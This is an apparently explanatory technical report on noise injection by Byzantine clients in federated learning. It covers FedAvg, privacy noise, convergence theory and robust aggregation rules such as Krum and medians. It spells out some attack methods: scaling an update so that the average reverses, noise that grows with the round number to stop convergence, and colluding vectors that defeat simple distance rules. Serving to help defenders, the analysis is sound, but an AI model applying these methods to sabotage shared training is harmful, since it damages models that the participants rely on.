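# Noise Injection Attacks on Federated Training

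## Federated training and the two kinds of added noise

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. A central server holds the model, and the data owners (phones, hospitals, banks) act as clients. Each client computes an improvement to the model from its own records and sends the server only that improvement, called an update. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name and the basic algorithm, with phones in mind. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) cites Google's and Apple's phone keyboards as products that used it, along with proposals for joint training by small groups of medical or financial organizations.

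Suppose twenty hospitals train a model this way. Nineteen send honest updates, and the twentieth sends a random number for every parameter of the model. The server has never seen any hospital's records, so it cannot recompute the update to check it. If it averages the twenty updates, as the basic algorithm does, it adds one twentieth of the attacker's random values to the model each round. This is the simplest form of noise injection attack. Defending against it is harder because an honest hospital may also add random numbers to its update, to keep the update from revealing patients' records.

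### One round of training

Avent and colleagues describe a typical round of training. The server selects some clients, which download the current model and each compute an update on their own data. The server then combines the updates and uses the result to change the model. When the clients are phones, a round typically involves 50 to 5,000 devices, and training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds. When the clients are organizations, there are usually between 2 and 100, and most take part in every round.

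Clients can compute their updates in two ways. In the simpler one, which McMahan and colleagues call FedSGD, client i computes the gradient gᵢ of the loss on its own data. The gradient is a vector with one entry per parameter, and it points in the direction in which the error grows fastest, so the server steps the other way:

w_new = w − η · Σ pᵢgᵢ

Here w is the vector of model parameters, η is the step size, and pᵢ is the share of all training examples that client i holds (1/n if all n clients hold equal amounts).

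Equivalently, each client can take this step itself, computing wᵢ = w − ηgᵢ, and the server can average the resulting models. Clients can then take more than one step before reporting, and in Federated Averaging (FedAvg) they take many. For example, a client with 600 examples that goes through them 20 times in batches of 50 takes 240 steps. It then sends either its new parameters wᵢ or the change Δᵢ = wᵢ − w, which are equivalent because the server already knows w.

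Averaging whole models is riskier than averaging gradients. McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models trained from different random starting points and got a bad model. When both started from the same point, the average did much better on the full training set than either model alone. FedAvg relies on this effect by starting every client in a round from the same w. It also relies on clients following the protocol. McMahan and colleagues listed corrupted updates among the problems of a real deployment but left them outside the scope of their work.

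The aggregation rule is the function the server uses to combine all updates into one step. Averaging is one example, and later sections describe others. This report uses the notation below throughout.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | number of clients in a round |
| f | number of those clients that are Byzantine (defined below) |
| d | number of model parameters, hence the length of every update |
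| σ | standard deviation, in each coordinate, of the noise an attacker sends |
| s | standard deviation, in each coordinate, of the noise an honest client adds for privacy |
| G | upper bound on the norm (length) of a gradient |
| b | number of examples in the batch behind one gradient |

The variance of a random vector is its expected squared distance from its mean. If each of its d coordinates has standard deviation σ, the variance is dσ², so noise that looks small in each coordinate is large in total when d is large. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the squared norm of the expected aggregated update, which is the useful part of the server's step, divided by the variance of the aggregated update.

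A small digit-recognition network in McMahan and colleagues' experiments has 199,210 parameters. Suppose twenty clients train it, nineteen of them send the same update of norm 1, and the last sends pure noise with σ = 0.1. The average then contains a signal of norm 0.95 and noise with a total variance of 199,210 × 0.01 / 400, or about 5. The SNR is 0.18, and the noise in the step is typically more than twice as long as the signal. The next section covers how such a ratio affects convergence.

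### The attacker and the attack

The standard model of a misbehaving client comes from distributed computing, where a Byzantine fault can produce any output. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues applied it to gradient descent in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017). In their model, each honest client sends an independent random vector whose mean is the true gradient. A Byzantine client may send any vector, and if it sends nothing, the server treats its vector as zero. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) adds that the set of Byzantine clients can change from round to round, and that the server may know how many there are but not which they are.

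Byzantine gradients can arise without malice. In *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021) count software bugs and mislabeled data as sources. Avent and colleagues describe a milder case, in which a phone's low-resolution camera yields noisy features and so a noisy update.

Papers differ in what they assume the attacker knows and can do. Blanchard and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the aggregation rule and the vectors that honest clients send, and who can coordinate all f clients. In *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026) still allow collusion, and their attacker can adapt to whatever the server publishes, but it cannot read honest clients' messages or impersonate them. In both cases the server follows the protocol.

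A noise injection attack needs far less than this. In *FedGreed* (2025), each malicious client works alone, with its own training data and the model updates of the current round. A proof that covers every possible vector also covers noise, but an experiment with noise alone doesn't show what a better-informed attacker could do. The number of clients also affects how often an attacker can act. If the server samples a few thousand phones out of hundreds of millions, a malicious phone may be chosen once or never, while a malicious hospital among twenty can attack in every round.

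The attack takes two forms. With additive noise the client does its training honestly and then sends

Δ + z, with z drawn from a normal distribution with variance σ² in each coordinate,

so its true update is still inside the message. *FedGreed* defines the attack this way and lets the noise have a mean other than zero. Xia, Yu and Li (2025), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization*, use zero-mean noise added to the model weights. In their tests 2 of 10 clients attack for the first 600 of 1,000 rounds, with σ at 0.1 for two sets of small images and 0.2 for a set of faces.

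With replacement noise, the client sends z instead of its true update. *Phocas* (2018) gives an extreme example, replacing 6 of 20 gradients with Gaussian vectors that have a standard deviation of 200. *Mitigating Data Injection Attacks on Federated Learning* (2023) notes that random parameters ruin a model quickly but are fairly easy to detect, because they look nothing like what the other participants send. *Towards Attack-tolerant Federated Learning via Critical Parameter Analysis* (2023) uses a subtler version, in which the random vector follows the same distribution as the client's own model did before the attack.

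Some published attacks are hard to classify as additive or replacement noise. In *Federated Behavioural Planes* (2024), a client adds noise to the model it has just received and sends it back. This report counts that as replacement noise because the client has done no training, so only noise remains once the server subtracts the old model. The "Add noise" attack in *Distributed Byzantine Tolerant Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Era of Big Data* (2019) is similarly hard to classify. The paper's fifty participants exchange models directly, without a server, and attackers add Gaussian noise of variance 0.1 to the parameters of whichever participant has asked them for a model. Its "Random" attackers send numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This is replacement noise with a bias, because the numbers average 0.5 and push every parameter in the same direction.

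In all these cases the aim is to make the model worse at everything. Avent and colleagues call this an untargeted attack. They distinguish it from a targeted or backdoor attack, in which the model keeps its general accuracy but errs on inputs the attacker chooses, such as labeling green cars as birds. They also warn that the boundary between the two is not sharp. Adding noise is clearly untargeted, because a random vector does not steer the model toward any chosen error. Papers differ on how to classify other simple attacks. *FedGreed* classifies flipping training labels as targeted and *Towards Attack-tolerant Federated Learning via Critical Parameter Analysis* classifies it as untargeted, but both classify Gaussian noise as untargeted.

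Xia and colleagues cite two papers on differential privacy as their source for the Gaussian noise attack. The attack uses the same formula as a standard method of protecting data.

### Noise that honest clients add

An update can give away the data behind it. McMahan and colleagues mention a simple case: if a model's inputs are word counts and a phone sends its full gradient, the non-zero entries show exactly which words the owner has typed. Differential privacy (DP) limits such leaks by making the output random. Call two datasets D and D′ neighbors if they differ in one record. A random procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbors and every set O of possible outputs,

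P[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, no output can be more than about 1.65 times as likely on one dataset as on its neighbor, so anyone who sees the output learns little about the record in which the two datasets differ. δ is a small allowance for outputs that break this limit. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy.

The definition can also protect a whole client, if neighboring datasets differ in everything one client holds. This user-level guarantee is stronger, and Xiang and colleagues argue that it is often the one that matters. Records in a specialized hospital resemble one another, so noise that hides each record separately can still leave the overall pattern in the hospital's data recoverable.

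To get such a guarantee for a gradient, one first has to know how far a single record can move it, and a raw gradient has no upper limit. Clipping supplies one. In the procedure of *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), the gradient g of each example becomes

g / max(1, ‖g‖/C)

where C is a threshold. A gradient of norm 5 with C = 1 shrinks to a fifth of its length and keeps its direction, while one of norm 0.5 stays as it is. This happens example by example, before any averaging; otherwise one extreme record could dominate the average. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) gives the reason for the next step: noise in proportion to the clipping threshold is enough to mask any one clipped example.

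The Gaussian mechanism adds that noise. Guerraoui and colleagues work it out for one client and one step. If no gradient is longer than G, replacing one example in a batch of b can at most turn a vector of length G into its opposite, which moves the batch average by 2G/b. Normal noise with standard deviation

s = 2G · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (bε)

in every coordinate then makes the step (ε, δ)-private, for ε and δ between 0 and 1. Stronger privacy calls for more noise and a bigger batch for less.

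Their experiments use G = 0.01, b = 50 and δ = 10⁻⁶. If ε is 0.5, chosen here for illustration, s is about 0.0042. Noise of this scale is added to every coordinate, so even in their model, which has only 69 parameters, the noise vector has a typical length of 0.035, or 3.5 times the maximum length of a clipped gradient. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.6 million parameters, the same settings would give noise about 2,000 times that maximum, so an honest client can send a message that is almost all noise.

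The formula also covers only a single step, so it understates the noise a full training run needs. Under the simplest accounting, the budgets of successive steps add up, so 1,000 steps at ε = 0.5 give a total of 500, which is too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* introduced a tighter method, the moments accountant, but the noise still has to grow with the length of the run if the total budget is fixed. The experiments in *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) use a standard deviation of τ√(T log(1/δ))/ε, where τ is the clipping threshold and T is the number of steps. By that formula, a run of 1,000 steps needs about 32 times the noise of a single step with the same budget.

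Who should add the noise depends on whom the clients trust, and papers disagree about this. Guerraoui and colleagues consider a server that everyone trusts with their data impractical, so in their design each client clips its gradient and adds its own noise before sending it. But Xiang and colleagues argue that in healthcare and finance the server is a trusted intermediary with legal accountability, and that the threat comes from outside auditors and curious clients. Their clients send clipped gradients, smoothed over time but free of noise, and the server adds noise once, after aggregation. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) deals with the same two industries but does not assume the server is trusted.

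Protecting privacy takes more noise when clients don't trust the server and add the noise themselves. If the server averages n updates that each carry noise of standard deviation s, noise of standard deviation s/√n remains in every coordinate. A trusted server that only has to hide one record in the average can add noise of s/n instead, which for twenty clients is about four and a half times less. This holds for plain averaging. Xiang and colleagues point out that robust aggregation rules often react more strongly to a change in one client's data, and the server must then add more noise. Avent and colleagues describe an intermediate arrangement in which each client adds a little noise and a cryptographic protocol, secure aggregation, reveals only the sum to the server. The combined noise can then equal what a trusted server would have added.

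Whether the server or the clients add the privacy noise affects how easily the server can detect attackers. A noisy update is suspect if the server adds the noise, because honest updates arrive clean. If the clients add it, every update is noisy and an attacker's may resemble the rest, and under secure aggregation the server cannot inspect individual updates. The server's operator therefore needs to know how much harm noise of a given size does, whether anything distinguishes an attacker's noise from privacy noise, and whether to discard a noisy update or give it less weight.

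## What noise does to plain averaging, as theory stood by 2017

The theory of noisy gradients is much older than the study of noise attacks. Stochastic gradient descent computes each gradient from a small random sample of the data, so every step contains some error. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) sets out the standard theory, whose convergence proofs allow for this error as long as it averages to zero and has a finite variance. Zero-mean Gaussian attack noise meets both conditions, so the same theory describes the harm it does to plain averaging, once one knows how much of the noise reaches the averaged update.

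### How much noise reaches the average

Take n clients with equal amounts of data, f of them Byzantine, and suppose for now that every honestly computed update equals the true gradient g. Under additive noise the server's average is

A = g + (z₁ + … + z_f)/n.

Each noise vector z has mean zero, so the mean of A is still g. If the attackers draw their noise independently, the variances add up to f·dσ², and dividing a vector by n divides its variance by n². The attack therefore adds a variance of

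V = f·dσ²/n².

Under replacement noise only n − f gradients arrive, and the average becomes

A = a·g + (z₁ + … + z_f)/n, with a = (n − f)/n.

The variance is the same as before, but the signal is shorter by the factor a. The SNR is ‖g‖²/V for additive noise and a²‖g‖²/V for replacement noise.

In this example, 6 of 20 clients attack a model with 100,000 parameters, and the true gradient has norm 1. The larger σ below comes from the *Phocas* experiment.

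| σ | Form of noise | Norm of signal | Typical norm of noise | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | additive | 1 | 0.39 | 6.7 |
| 0.01 | replacement | 0.7 | 0.39 | 3.3 |
| 200 | additive | 1 | 7,746 | 0.000000017 |
| 200 | replacement | 0.7 | 7,746 | 0.000000008 |

For a fixed share of attackers, V falls as 1/n, so a larger federation dilutes independent noise. Attackers can undo some of this dilution by all sending the same random vector z. Their noise then adds up to f·z, which has f times the variance of the sum of f independent draws.

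Even at σ = 0.01, each attacker's vector has a norm of about 3.2, three times that of an honest one. This noise hardly changes how far the average moves along the gradient, because it is spread over 100,000 directions and its standard deviation in any one of them is only σ√f/n, or about 0.0012, after averaging. The harm comes from movement in the other directions, and its size depends on how sharply the loss curves there.

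### How large a step the server can take

Let F be the loss. The theory assumes that F is smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. It follows that, for a step from w to w′,

F(w′) ≤ F(w) + ∇F(w)·(w′ − w) + (L/2)‖w′ − w‖².

The middle term on the right is the change that the slope at w predicts, and the last term is the most that curvature can add to it. Putting in the server's step w′ = w − ηA and taking expectations gives the descent inequality:

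E[F(w′)] − F(w) ≤ −η·g·E[A] + (η²L/2)·E‖A‖².

Under additive noise E[A] = g and E‖A‖² = ‖g‖² + V, so the right side becomes

−η‖g‖² + (η²L/2)(‖g‖² + V).

The first term is the progress and the second is the cost of curvature, which the noise raises. The inequality guarantees a lower expected loss only if the sum is negative, that is, if

η < (2/L) · ‖g‖²/(‖g‖² + V) = (2/L) · SNR/(1 + SNR).

Without noise the limit is 2/L. An SNR of 1 halves it, and when the SNR is very small the limit is roughly proportional to it. The best step is half the limit, and it guarantees a decrease of

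(‖g‖²/2L) · SNR/(1 + SNR).

For replacement noise, the limit is 1/a times as large at a given SNR, because the server can lengthen its step to make up for the shorter signal. The expression above also gives the guaranteed decrease at the best step, with the lower SNR of replacement noise. In the example, replacement noise leaves the server 77% of the progress it could guarantee without an attack when σ = 0.01, and about eight billionths of it when σ = 200.

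These figures assume a gradient norm of 1. Near a minimum, the gradient shrinks but the attacker's noise does not. At a gradient norm of 0.1, the SNR for σ = 0.01 is 0.033 instead of 3.3, and even the best step size makes only 3% of the progress possible without noise. An attack that is almost harmless early in training can therefore dominate it later.

### Constant and decreasing step sizes

In practice the server does not know the SNR and cannot pick the best step each round. Suppose it keeps η constant, at 1/L or less. Under additive noise the descent inequality then simplifies to an expected change of at most −(η/2)‖g‖² + η²LV/2 per round. Summing this over K rounds, and using the fact that the loss cannot fall below some minimum value F_min, gives

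average of E‖g‖² over K rounds ≤ ηLV + 2(F(w₁) − F_min)/(Kη).

More rounds shrink the second term but do not change the first, ηLV. Bottou and colleagues derive this floor for any smooth loss, including the non-convex losses of neural networks. For replacement noise, both terms are 1/a times as large.

An upper bound alone does not prove that training stalls, but in a simple case one can compute the outcome exactly. Let F(w) = ½‖w‖², a round bowl whose gradient at w is w itself, so L = 1. Under replacement noise each round multiplies w by (1 − ηa) and adds noise of variance η²V. The expected squared distance from the minimum then settles at

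ηV / (a(2 − ηa)).

If the model starts at distance 1 from the minimum, with η = 0.1 and the same six attackers as before, it ends up about 0.11 away when σ = 0.01 and about 2,100 away when σ = 200.

A smaller step lowers the error floor but slows training. Bottou and colleagues describe a common approach, which is to run with a fixed step size until progress stalls, then halve it and repeat. Each new step size needs twice as many rounds as the one before. Proofs usually use a smooth schedule instead, one that meets two conditions from Robbins and Monro. The step sizes must add up to infinity, so the model can travel any distance, and their squares must have a finite sum, so the accumulated noise stays finite. A schedule proportional to 1/k in round k meets both.

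With such a schedule, noise of constant variance no longer leaves a floor. For a non-convex loss, Bottou and colleagues prove that the expected squared gradient norm cannot stay above any positive level forever. For a strongly convex loss, one that curves upward by at least some c > 0 in every direction, they also bound the speed. Once the influence of the starting point has worn off, and with a well-chosen schedule, the expected gap to the minimum loss after k rounds is at most about

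2LM / (c²μ²k).

M is the total variance of the averaged update, including the honest clients' sampling error, and μ is the fraction of the gradient that remains in the update's mean. μ is 1 for additive noise and a for replacement noise. Under the bound, the number of rounds needed to reach a given accuracy is therefore proportional to M/μ².

If each honest gradient has a sampling variance of 1, the average of twenty has M = 0.05 without an attack. Additive noise with σ = 0.01 raises M to 0.20, which quadruples the number of rounds needed. Replacement noise at the same σ multiplies the number of rounds by about 7.6, and at σ = 200 by about 2.4 billion. Training still converges mathematically, but a job that needed 1,000 rounds without the attack would then need more than two trillion.

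### What a single client can force

Blanchard and colleagues proved a result in 2017 that seems to contradict this. Their Lemma 1 concerns any rule that adds up the clients' vectors with fixed non-zero weights λ₁, …, λ_n, and it shows that a single Byzantine client can make the output equal any vector U it likes. The proof takes one line. If client n is the attacker, it sends

Vₙ = (1/λₙ) · (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁),

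and when the server forms the weighted sum, everything except U cancels. Suppose nineteen clients send g and the attacker wants the average of all twenty to be −g, so that the server steps uphill. It sends −39g. The lemma also covers weighting by amount of data, as in Federated Averaging. Blanchard and colleagues note that the server could cancel the attack by setting λₙ to zero, but it would first have to find out which client is Byzantine.

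The lemma implies that a server needs a nonlinear rule, such as the paper's own rule Krum, to withstand arbitrary vectors. It does not imply that random noise stops plain averaging from converging. The attacker in the proof knows what every other client sends and uses that knowledge to choose a vector that changes the mean of the average. In the example, g·E[A] equals −‖g‖², whereas the convergence proofs require it to be at least μ‖g‖² for some positive μ. Under zero-mean noise, plain averaging always meets this requirement if at least one client is honest. If nineteen of twenty clients send only noise of fixed variance, μ is 1/20, and training with a decreasing step size still converges, though extremely slowly.

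An attacker needs the other clients' vectors only to control the average exactly. Sending −39 times its own estimate of the gradient would also reverse the average, with some error. This attack has an advantage over noise because its contribution has a consistent direction, which smaller step sizes and more rounds do not average away. Noise with a non-zero mean, which *FedGreed* allows, has some of the same effect because it adds a fixed bias of f/n times that mean to the average in every round.

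Xia and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on Federated Averaging, with 2 of 10 clients attacking. In one test, the attackers reversed the sign of their model weights. If all clients hold nearly the same weights, this reversal shrinks the averaged model to 0.6 times its proper size each round. Federated Averaging fell behind their proposed method by 56% in test accuracy on handwritten digits and 37% on clothing images. Under Gaussian noise, the only gap they quantified was 8.75%, on a small set of faces. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ, but the results fit the theory that a consistent bias does more harm than zero-mean noise.

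### Noise that does stop training

The proofs of convergence with decreasing steps need the variance to stay below a fixed limit, but an attacker can raise its noise from round to round. In the bowl example F(w) = ½‖w‖², with additive noise and step size 1/k in round k, the model after k rounds is exactly minus the average of all the noise vectors received so far. If each vector has variance V, the expected squared distance from the minimum is V/k, which goes to zero. If the variance in round k is kV instead, the expected squared distance approaches V/2. An attacker can therefore prevent convergence, even when the server follows a textbook schedule, with noise whose standard deviation grows only as the square root of the round number.

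Large noise can also cause numerical overflow, which the theory leaves out because it assumes exact real numbers. Suppose the server takes one gradient step with η = 0.1 under the σ = 200 attack. Every weight shifts by a random amount of typical size 2.4. In a layer where each unit adds up 1,000 inputs, weights of that size multiply the signal by about 77, and three such layers multiply it by more than 450,000. The largest finite number in the common 16-bit floating-point format is 65,504. Once an intermediate result overflows, the gradients can become infinite or undefined, and averaging them makes the shared model undefined too. Smaller noise can do similar damage without overflow. A deep network has no single smoothness constant L because its curvature grows with its weights, so a step size that was safe at the start may be far too large later.

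### Why averaging weight changes is more exposed

So far the server has multiplied the average of the gradients it receives by η, which also scales down the attacker's noise. In Federated Averaging the clients apply the learning rate, so after one local step at rate η an honest client sends −ηg. The attacker can still send noise z at any scale, and the server adds the average of all messages to the model without multiplying it by η. Noise of standard deviation σ therefore has the same effect as gradient noise of standard deviation σ/η.

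If the gradient has norm 1, η is 0.01 and each client takes five similar steps, an honest weight change has a norm of about 0.05. When the six attackers replace their weight changes with noise of σ = 0.01, the SNR is about 0.008, compared with 3.3 when clients send gradients. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, clients take ten steps at a learning rate of 0.05, so noise of standard deviation 0.1 on the weights has the same effect as noise of standard deviation 2 on the sum of a client's ten gradients.

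Lowering the learning rate also no longer helps. In the bowl example, with one local step per round and additive noise on the weight changes, the expected squared distance settles at V/(η(2 − η)). This floor rises from 5.3V at η = 0.1 to 50V at η = 0.01, because a smaller honest step pulls the model back more weakly while the noise stays the same. If the clients' rate falls as 1/k, the expected squared distance grows without limit, roughly as kV/3.

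The server can multiply the averaged weight change by its own decreasing step size while the clients keep theirs fixed. With one local step, this is gradient averaging again, so noise of fixed variance averages out. The basic form of Federated Averaging has no such server step size.

### Later results on noisy channels

The same problem arises when phones transmit model weights as analog radio signals, because the channel adds random noise to each message, much as an attacker using additive noise would. Wei and Shen (2021), in *Federated Learning over Noisy Channels*, asked how small this noise must be for Federated Averaging to keep its usual convergence rate, at which the expected squared distance from the optimum falls as 1/T over T rounds. They assume smooth, strongly convex losses and a learning rate proportional to 1/t in round t. They define SNR differently from above, as the squared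 norm of the vector one client sends divided by the variance of the noise on that vector.

The first theorem covers clients that send their whole model. The noise variance must then fall as 1/t², and because the size of the model stays roughly constant, the SNR must grow as t². For noise on the clients' messages, this means that the standard deviation of the noise remaining in each coordinate of the averaged model must not exceed the previous round's learning rate. The theorem lets each client have a different noise level, so one can apply it to an attack by setting the honest clients' noise to zero. For the six attackers with σ = 0.01, the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 0.0012 per coordinate. The condition holds early in training and fails once the learning rate drops below that value. Even while it holds, the noise increases the constant in front of 1/T by a term proportional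 to the number of parameters.

For clients that send weight changes, Wei and Shen prove that a constant SNR is enough. Honest weight changes become smaller as training converges, so a constant SNR means that the noise shrinks at the same pace. A transmitter achieves this by amplifying its shrinking signal to fixed power before sending it, and the receiver scales signal and noise back down together. An attacker has no reason to reduce its noise in this way, so the result does not guarantee that Federated Averaging withstands an attack. If the attacker keeps σ fixed, its noise stays the same while the squared norm of honest updates falls as 1/t², so the SNR does too.

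Channel noise does no lasting damage while it is smaller than the sampling error of ordinary training, a principle Wei and Shen call "flying under the radar." Their conditions are sufficient, but they do not prove that the conditions are necessary. They report that letting the SNR grow more slowly than t² made their trained models worse.

Upadhyay and Hashemi (2023), in *Improved Convergence Analysis and SNR Control Strategies for Federated Learning*, drop the requirement of strong convexity and reach a milder conclusion about client noise. They first analyze a single gradient step with noise e on the gradient and noise ν on the model that the client received. In their bound on the average squared gradient norm, the variance of e is multiplied by ηL and the variance of ν by L². A small step size η therefore suppresses noise from clients to the server but not noise from the server to clients.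 They extend the result to Federated Averaging, where the effect of constant client noise falls as 1/√K over K rounds.

That extension does not carry over to an attack on weight changes, because each client's noise enters the averaged weight change directly in the algorithm, while the proof's equation for the same step multiplies the noise by the learning rate. The mild result therefore applies to noise on gradients, or to noise that shrinks with the learning rate. In the paper's experiments on four sets of small images, models did not converge when noise with a constant standard deviation of 0.2 was added to messages both to and from the server. Reducing the noise over the rounds brought training close to the noise-free result. To keep the noise-free rate, the paper recommends that the variance fall as 1/√k for messages to the server and as 1/k for messages to clients.

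### Noise with infinite variance

Instead of Gaussian noise, an attacker can use noise from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are so common that the variance is infinite. Theorists describe such noise z by a tail index p between 1 and 2, where the expected value of ‖z‖^p is finite but that of ‖z‖² may be infinite. When p = 2, the variance is finite.

In the bowl example with step size 1/k, the model equals minus the average of past noise. If the noise has infinite variance, the expected loss is infinite in every round, but the model's typical distance from the minimum can still shrink, at a rate of about k^−(1−1/p). Halving that distance takes 4 times as many rounds when p = 2, 8 times as many when p = 1.5 and 64 times as many when p = 1.2. At p = 1 the distance may not shrink at all. The average of any number of draws from the Cauchy distribution, which has no mean, is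 as widely spread as a single draw, so under Cauchy noise the model never settles.

Heavy-tailed noise also occurs without an attacker, so an occasional enormous update is weak evidence of malice. *Federated Stochastic Minimax Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noises* (2025) traces heavy tails to differences between clients' data and notes that they often make federated training fail badly. Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Federated learning with heavy-tailed gradient noise and communication noise*, cite experiments in which plain gradient averaging diverged under such noise.

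Most remedies limit the length of a vector before using it to update the model. Yu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Stochastic Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, clip each client's noisy gradient and prove convergence with high probability, even if the variance is infinite. The TailOPT framework in *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025) also uses clipping and covers convex and non-convex losses. Having clients clip their own gradients does not protect against an attacker, who can skip the clipping.

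Zhao and Liu limit the size of each model update at the server. The server keeps a running estimate m of the gradient, to which each round's average contributes only a small fraction, and moves the model by a bounded function of m, such as m clipped to a maximum length. Clients send a correction computed from the same data on two successive models, which cancels part of the sampling error. The analysis allows heavy-tailed noise in both the messages and the gradients. For non-convex losses and full participation, the convergence rate is K^(−(p−1)/(2p−1)), which is K^(−1/3) at p = 2 and only K^(−1/7) at p = 1.2. For strongly convex losses, the rate is K^(−(1−1/p)), up to logarithmic factors and an arbitrarily small reduction in the exponent. The averaged noise in the bowl example has the same exponent.

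These guarantees require the noise to have mean zero regardless of what happened in earlier rounds, so they apply to few attackers other than those that send additive noise. Even for those attackers, bounding the step limits only how far the model moves in one round. If each round contributes a tenth of its average to m, a single noise vector of norm 7,746 enters m with norm 775 and takes more than 60 rounds to decay below 1. For most of that time, the noise determines the direction in which the model moves.

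## The first robust rules and the Gaussian attack test, 2017 to 2019

A server that receives each update separately can compare the updates before combining them, as well as limit the length of its steps. The first robust aggregation rules, published from 2017 on, use such comparisons to try to keep the server's step near the mean of the honest updates, whatever the Byzantine clients send. Large random noise is one of the easiest attacks for these rules to counter, because in a model with many parameters it lies far from every honest update.

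### Why large noise stands out

The squared norm of a noise vector is a sum of d independent squares, each with mean σ². When d is large, the norm is therefore close to σ√d, with a standard deviation of about σ/√2 that does not grow with d. The digit-recognition network in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* has two hidden layers of 128 units and 118,282 parameters in total, so noise with σ = 200 has a norm of about 68,800, give or take a few hundred.

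Honest gradients also vary because of sampling error. Let σ_h be their standard deviation in each coordinate. An honest gradient then typically lies at a distance r = σ_h√d from the true gradient g. Independent random vectors in high dimension are almost at right angles to one another, so their squared lengths add up:

| Pair of vectors | Typical squared distance |
|---|---|
| two honest gradients | 2r² |
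| an honest gradient and replacement noise | r² + ‖g‖² + dσ² |
| two independent noise vectors | 2dσ² |

Large noise vectors are even farther from each other than from the honest gradients, so they do not form a group that the server could mistake for the honest one.

Distance-based rules can no longer detect the attacker once dσ² falls to about r², but noise that small does little harm to a plain average. It adds a variance of at most f·r²/n², while the honest clients' sampling error contributes (n − f)·r²/n², so 6 attackers among 20 clients raise the variance by at most 43%. Independent noise is therefore either easy to detect or fairly harmless, and the attacks that later passed these rules used coordinated vectors.

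### Krum

The simplest distance-based rule chooses the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues show that two colluding attackers can defeat this rule. One sends a vector so remote that it pulls the average of all vectors far away, and the other sends that average. The average always has the smallest sum of squared distances, so the server chooses it.

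A second approach is to look at every subset of n − f vectors and keep the most compact one. This resists vectors far from the rest but requires too much computation. There are 38,760 subsets to check for 20 clients with 6 attackers, and about 3 × 10²⁵ for 100 clients with 30.

Blanchard and colleagues combined the two ideas in Krum, which they named after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire. The server must choose a value of f in advance. It then does the following in each round:

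1. It computes the squared distance between every two vectors, which is 190 distances for 20 clients.
2. For each vector, it finds the n − f − 2 nearest others and adds up their squared distances. The sum is the vector's score. With n = 20 and f = 6, each score has 12 terms.
3. It takes the vector with the lowest score as its step and ignores all the rest. If two scores are equal, the client with the smaller identifier wins.

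This example has 14 honest clients, so the 12 terms in each honest vector's score can all come from its 13 honest neighbors, and the score is about 24r². A replacement noise vector scores about 12(r² + ‖g‖² + dσ²). In the digit network with σ = 200, that is about 57 billion, so in practice Krum will never choose the noise vector.

Using n − f − 2 neighbors matters against less obvious attackers. Krum compares each of the 20 vectors with the 19 others and counts the nearest 12 as neighbors, leaving out 7. At most 6 of those 7 can be Byzantine, so at least one is honest, and it lies at least as far away as every neighbor. The distances between honest vectors therefore limit how much Byzantine vectors can raise an honest client's score. If Krum chooses a Byzantine vector, that vector's score must be no higher than any honest client's, so it cannot lie far from the honest vectors.

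Krum uses only one client's gradient per round, so it loses the benefit of averaging. Multi-Krum instead averages the m vectors with the lowest scores. When m = 14 and the noise is large, these are exactly the 14 honest vectors.

### Medians and trimmed means

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. The server sorts the 20 values it received for that parameter and takes the midpoint between the 10th and the 11th. Large zero-mean noise is about equally likely to fall above or below the honest values. If three of the six noise values land on each side, the result is the median of the honest values.

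If all six land on the same side, which happens in about 3% of coordinates, the median is still the midpoint of two honest values. For normally distributed honest gradients, it is off by about 0.56σ_h. Over all coordinates, the typical shift is about 0.22σ_h. This shift is no larger for σ = 200 than for σ = 1, provided both are much larger than σ_h, because the median depends on which side a value falls on, not how far out it is.

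The trimmed mean drops the f largest and the f smallest values in each coordinate and averages the n − 2f that remain. If six of 20 values are noise, three at each end, it removes all six along with six honest values. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* describes a rule that discards fewer honest values, called mean around median, which averages the n − f values closest to the median. *Phocas* does the same with the values closest to the trimmed mean. When the six noise values are far from the rest, both rules average the 14 honest ones.

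These rules run in time roughly proportional to n·d, like averaging, whereas Krum needs about n²·d. They also withstand noise spread across all clients. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* simulated transmission errors by flipping bits in one of the 20 clients' values in each of the first 1,000 coordinates. Every client's vector ended up with some errors, so Krum had no clean vector to choose and got stuck at a bad solution. The coordinate-wise median and mean around median kept working because 19 of the 20 values in each coordinate were still correct.

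### The geometric median

The geometric median is the point with the smallest sum of distances, not squared distances, to the n vectors. If every vector pulled on a point with the same force at any distance, the pulls would cancel at the geometric median.

Six large noise vectors pull in nearly perpendicular directions, so their combined force is √6, or about 2.4. The honest vectors pull back more strongly the farther the point moves from their center, and the forces balance when the point has moved about 0.18r. If the attackers all send the same huge vector, their combined force is 6 and the point moves about 0.47r. Neither displacement depends on σ, as long as σ is large.

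There is no closed formula for the geometric median. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* cites an algorithm that approximates it in time nearly proportional to n·d.

### Norm clipping

With norm clipping, the server itself clips every update to a threshold C and then averages as usual.

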